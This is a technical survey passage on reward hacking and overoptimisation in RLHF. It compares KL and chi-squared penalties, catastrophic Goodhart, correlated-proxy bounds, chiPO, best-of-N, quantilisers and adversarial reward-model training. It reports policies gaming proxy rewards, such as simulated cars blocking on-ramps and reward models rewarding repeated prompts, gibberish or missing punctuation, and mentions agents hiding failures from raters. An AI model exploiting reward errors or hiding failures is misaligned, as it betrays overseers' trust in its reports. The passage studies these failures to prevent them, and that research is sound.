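Ordinary RLHF already includes a defence that doesn't need a list of candidate rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that penalising a policy for leaving its reference policy is equivalent to optimising against an imaginary adversary who changes the reward. If Δ(y) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, then

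E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ].

The adversary may choose any Δ for which exp(Δ/β) averages at most 1 over the reference policy's responses.

To see why, write the adversary's damage minus the penalty as a single logarithm:

E_π[Δ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · E_π[log(π_ref · exp(Δ/β) / π)].

The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Here the average inside the logarithm is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and the damage can't exceed the penalty. The policy therefore earns at least its penalised score when the true reward differs from the learned one by any allowed Δ. The damage equals the penalty when Δ = β · log(π/π_ref).

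Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the reward model scores them 2 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. The worst allowed change lowers the first score by 0.57 and raises the second by 1.43, so both answers are worth 1.43. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, meaning that the optimal policy can't gain by changing its mixture of answers against the worst adversary.

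The adversary has to raise some rewards to lower others, but a small raise elsewhere lets it lower the reward of a rare response by a lot. Take a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, again with β = 1. By raising every other reward by 0.01, the adversary can lower this one by 9.2. A KL penalty doesn't cover a larger error on this response unless the other rewards rise further.

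The same duality holds for other penalties, including the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1.

With a penalty of (β/2) · χ², the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies mean(Δ) + Var(Δ)/(2β) ≤ 0, where the mean and variance are taken over the reference policy's responses. Raising the other rewards by 0.01 now lets the adversary lower the reward of the one-in-a-million response by about 140. As a response's probability p shrinks, the largest reduction covered grows like 1/√p, compared with log(1/p) for KL.

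That rate matches what a developer can learn from ratings of the reference policy's responses. If the model's root mean squared error on those responses is ε, its error on a response that the policy gives with probability p can be as large as ε/√p. Neither penalty corrects errors on responses that the reference policy gives often.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that chance is 1/t³ under the reference policy. Another policy can raise it to 10/t for some large t, behave like the reference policy otherwise, and score at least about 10 points higher on average.

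| Error threshold t | Share of responses with such errors | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As t grows, the KL penalty shrinks toward zero while the gain in score remains. Almost all responses are unchanged, so the true reward is about the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the policy in the first row would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

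The chi-squared penalty works in this example because the errors have finite variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the policy's average error to ε · √(1 + χ²). If the chance of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared penalty would vanish as well.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the policy's true reward grow without bound.

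They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama, the scores of the larger model, Starling 7B, were roughly normally distributed. Its results on random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit. Using the best string it found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

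This suggests that the two models' errors were light-tailed, but it is much harder to defend the assumption that errors are independent of the true reward. In the length example, both depend on length, so increasing the error eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues also expect that real errors aren't independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked. Their theorem shows that a harmful policy with a high penalised score exists, but training might find a different policy. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case.

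### Proxies that correlate with the truth

A developer may find it easier to estimate how well the proxy correlates with the true reward than to bound the proxy's error directly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the situations and actions that a reference policy visits, so the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does.

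To see what a correlation guarantees, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Then

true reward = ρ · proxy + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nothing else about Z is known. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of g, the worst possible Z gives

true gain ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive this bound and train policies to maximise it. The earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, (g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ, is looser, but both bounds are positive exactly when g² > (1 − ρ²)χ², so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies.

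The guarantee holds only for fairly small searches. Choosing the best of K responses has a chi-squared divergence of (K − 1)²/(2K − 1). With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.6, the bound guarantees an improvement for K up to 7. Raising the correlation to 0.9 extends this only to about 55. Larger searches may still help, but knowing the correlation isn't enough to show that they will.

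Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in several simulations where the proxy was known to be hackable. In one, autonomous cars earned proxy reward for high average traffic speed and learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could drive freely. The table shows true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The chatbot's true reward was the score from a larger reward model.

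| Training | Traffic | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | – |

Much of the improvement came from penalising unusual situations as well as unusual actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and chi-squared beat KL only slightly. In the pandemic simulation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on situations.

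These are favourable conditions, because the table reports each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure true reward often enough to choose the weights this way would have less need for the proxy.

### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the policy's implied reward. Their method, χPO, changes one line of the algorithm by adding the ratio π/π_ref to its logarithm.

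The change reduces how much a high score can raise a response's probability. When scores span 3 points, the KL penalty allows an increase of up to about 20 times at β = 1 and 400 times at β = 0.5. Under chi-squared, the limits are about 4 times at β = 1 and 7 times at β = 0.5.

An adaptation of their main example shows the benefit. The reference policy gives a familiar answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 times. The rest of the time it gives a worthless answer. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 comparisons contains neither unusual answer, so a developer with such a dataset can't tell which of the two is better. Suppose the reward model happens to favour the unusual answer worth 0.

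With β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time and earns 0.02, while a policy with the corresponding chi-squared penalty gives it 0.6% of the time and earns 0.50. With a KL penalty nearly three times as heavy, the first policy would earn 0.47, so careful tuning recovers most of the loss here. But the KL penalty can shrink only very slowly as the dataset grows, and Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best β, DPO needs far more data than χPO to match the familiar answer.

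Their guarantee for χPO assumes that the model class contains the true reward, so it covers gaps in the data but not structural misspecification. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It takes the reward model as given and assumes only that its root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε, whatever the cause of the error.

Some loss is unavoidable. Let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy one hopes to match. Any method of choosing responses will fall short of that policy by at least ¼ · ε · √C under some true reward consistent with ε. If ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. More computing power can't remove it, because the information about the true reward is missing.

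Best-of-N sampling can come close to this limit when the reference policy covers good responses very well and N is well chosen, but it gets worse if N is too large. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a sampling rule with a chi-squared penalty. On school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while that of their method levelled off.

A developer can estimate ε by having people rate the reference policy's responses, and the estimate will include structural error on those responses. ε is easier to justify than c in the length example, but it gives the policy less freedom. If the reference policy never writes more than 100 words, any longer answer has an infinite penalty, and the policy can get at most 0.75.

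### Quantilisation

A cruder method needs no estimate of the error's size. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a proposal by its research fellow Jessica Taylor called a quantiliser. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

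average cost ≤ (reference policy's average cost)/q.

If the reference policy does serious harm once in 100,000 responses, picking at random from the 1% that the proxy rates highest does serious harm at most once in 1,000. This limit holds however much the proxy overrates harmful responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple, without needing to inspect it, from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also asks how to estimate the expected harm or choose an acceptable level of risk.

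In the length example, suppose the reference policy writes answers of 0 to 100 words, with every length equally likely. Picking from the top tenth gives answers of 90 to 100 words and raises the average true reward from 0.42 to 0.72. But if the reference policy writes up to 400 words, the top tenth contains answers of 360 to 400 words, and the average true reward falls from 0.67 to 0.19.

The second case violates a condition that *when to use quantilization* considers necessary, which is that people may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they themselves often make. The post also notes that the quantiliser gives the best lower bound when the unmodelled part of the reward can only lower the total. If that part can also raise the total by a large amount, the argument for quantilising is weaker.

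*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilisers will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict a system's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is right. Heavy-tailed errors can also remove their benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, responses selected for scoring above a very high threshold are on average no better than ordinary ones.

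### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a more general theory of acting when no complete hypothesis is true. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, it might specify every even-numbered digit in a sequence and allow the odd-numbered digits to be anything.

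Under each such hypothesis, the agent rates a plan by its lowest expected reward over the set. It then weights the hypotheses by their prior probabilities. When it updates, the agent also has to keep track of the reward it would have received if it had observed something else. Otherwise, planning for the worst case might lead it to abandon its own plan halfway through.

In the length example, a useful hypothesis would be that the line is within 0.0625 of the truth up to 100 words and that longer answers could be worthless. The agent would then write 100 words and earn 0.75. Its prior doesn't have to contain a correct complete reward function, but at least one of the partial descriptions must be correct. A description vague enough to be certainly true would give the agent no reason to prefer any length. With this theory, people can state a modest assumption precisely, but they still have to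 choose it.

### Locating the error

In control theory, the structured singular value μ shows that a controller can tolerate much larger errors when the engineer knows where they are. Knowing where the error is also gives a better guarantee for correlated proxies. Suppose the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward is 0.6, and a policy has a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 4. If Z, the part of true reward uncorrelated with the proxy, could be anything, the policy could lose as much as 0.79 of true reward. If Z can only be length, suitably rescaled, and the policy has moved average length by just 0.2 standard deviations, true reward must rise by at least 0.6 − 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.44.

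Liu and colleagues build this into a second version of their method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. An imaginary adversary chooses the weights, subject to the correlation. These weights show which features the policy is most vulnerable to, so a developer can repair the proxy.

The researchers trained policies in the same kinds of simulation as Laidlaw and colleagues. Each method did best on the criterion it was trained for. The general method had the highest worst-case reward over all correlated rewards, and the feature-based method had the highest worst-case reward when the reward was built from the assumed features. The researchers also tested the policies on features missing from training. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the proxy used speed but the true reward used commuting time. In these tests, the feature-based method lost much of its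 advantage, while the general method's performance barely changed.

The developer also has to choose ρ. Liu and colleagues trained policies at several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose ρ. Part of the gain over the earlier method came from a more careful estimate of how far the policy had strayed, since retraining the earlier method with that estimate also improved its worst case.

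Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the designer's proxy reward as evidence about the true reward only in the situations for which the designer wrote it. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target over grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. Many possible true rewards would explain that choice equally well, and some of them heavily penalize lava. A robot that plans cautiously over all of them goes around the lava, while one that simply optimizes the proxy may cross it. But this works only if some feature of the robot's input distinguishes lava from ordinary ground.

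### Training the reward model on its failures

Another approach is to find the errors and correct them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. They keep the responses whose two scores differ by an unusually large amount, and pair each with an ordinary response labelled as better. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the reward model's training data, retrain it, and repeat the process once.

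The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the attacking response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs tested. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

With a retrained reward model, policies improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. In a test with a gold reward model, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The process took 672 A100 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another.

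The errors that retraining fixed presumably came from gaps in the data, and the method is less suited to errors that come from the model class. Bukharin and colleagues also note that the search misses any bad response that all the reward models rate highly.

### The case for fresh feedback

Every method so far depends on something the original data can't fully supply: a value for c or ρ, a safe reference policy, the right features, or a second model with different errors. People can supply some of it by rating what the policy writes during training. In the length example, one rating of a 400-word answer, with the usual noise of 0.5, puts c at 0.20 ± 0.03, which thousands more ratings of short answers couldn't do. Within that range, the cautious policy writes between 173 and 236 words and earns at least 0.97.

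Fresh ratings don't help if the developer only uses them to refit the same straight line. Suppose the policy keeps writing 400-word answers until the data contain one for every ten short answers. The fitted slope falls from 0.81 to 0.14 but stays positive, so the policy still writes 400 words. The slope would stay positive however many more such ratings people gave. The developer also has to enlarge the model class or use the ratings to set a limit on the model's error.

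In the paper that introduces χPO, Huang and colleagues agree that collecting feedback during training can reduce overoptimisation, but consider it costly and often impractical. The cost depends on how many ratings each round needs, and a penalty on unusual responses can lower the cost by keeping the policy from changing too much between rounds. New feedback also includes the raters' errors, such as when they miss a failure that an agent has hidden.
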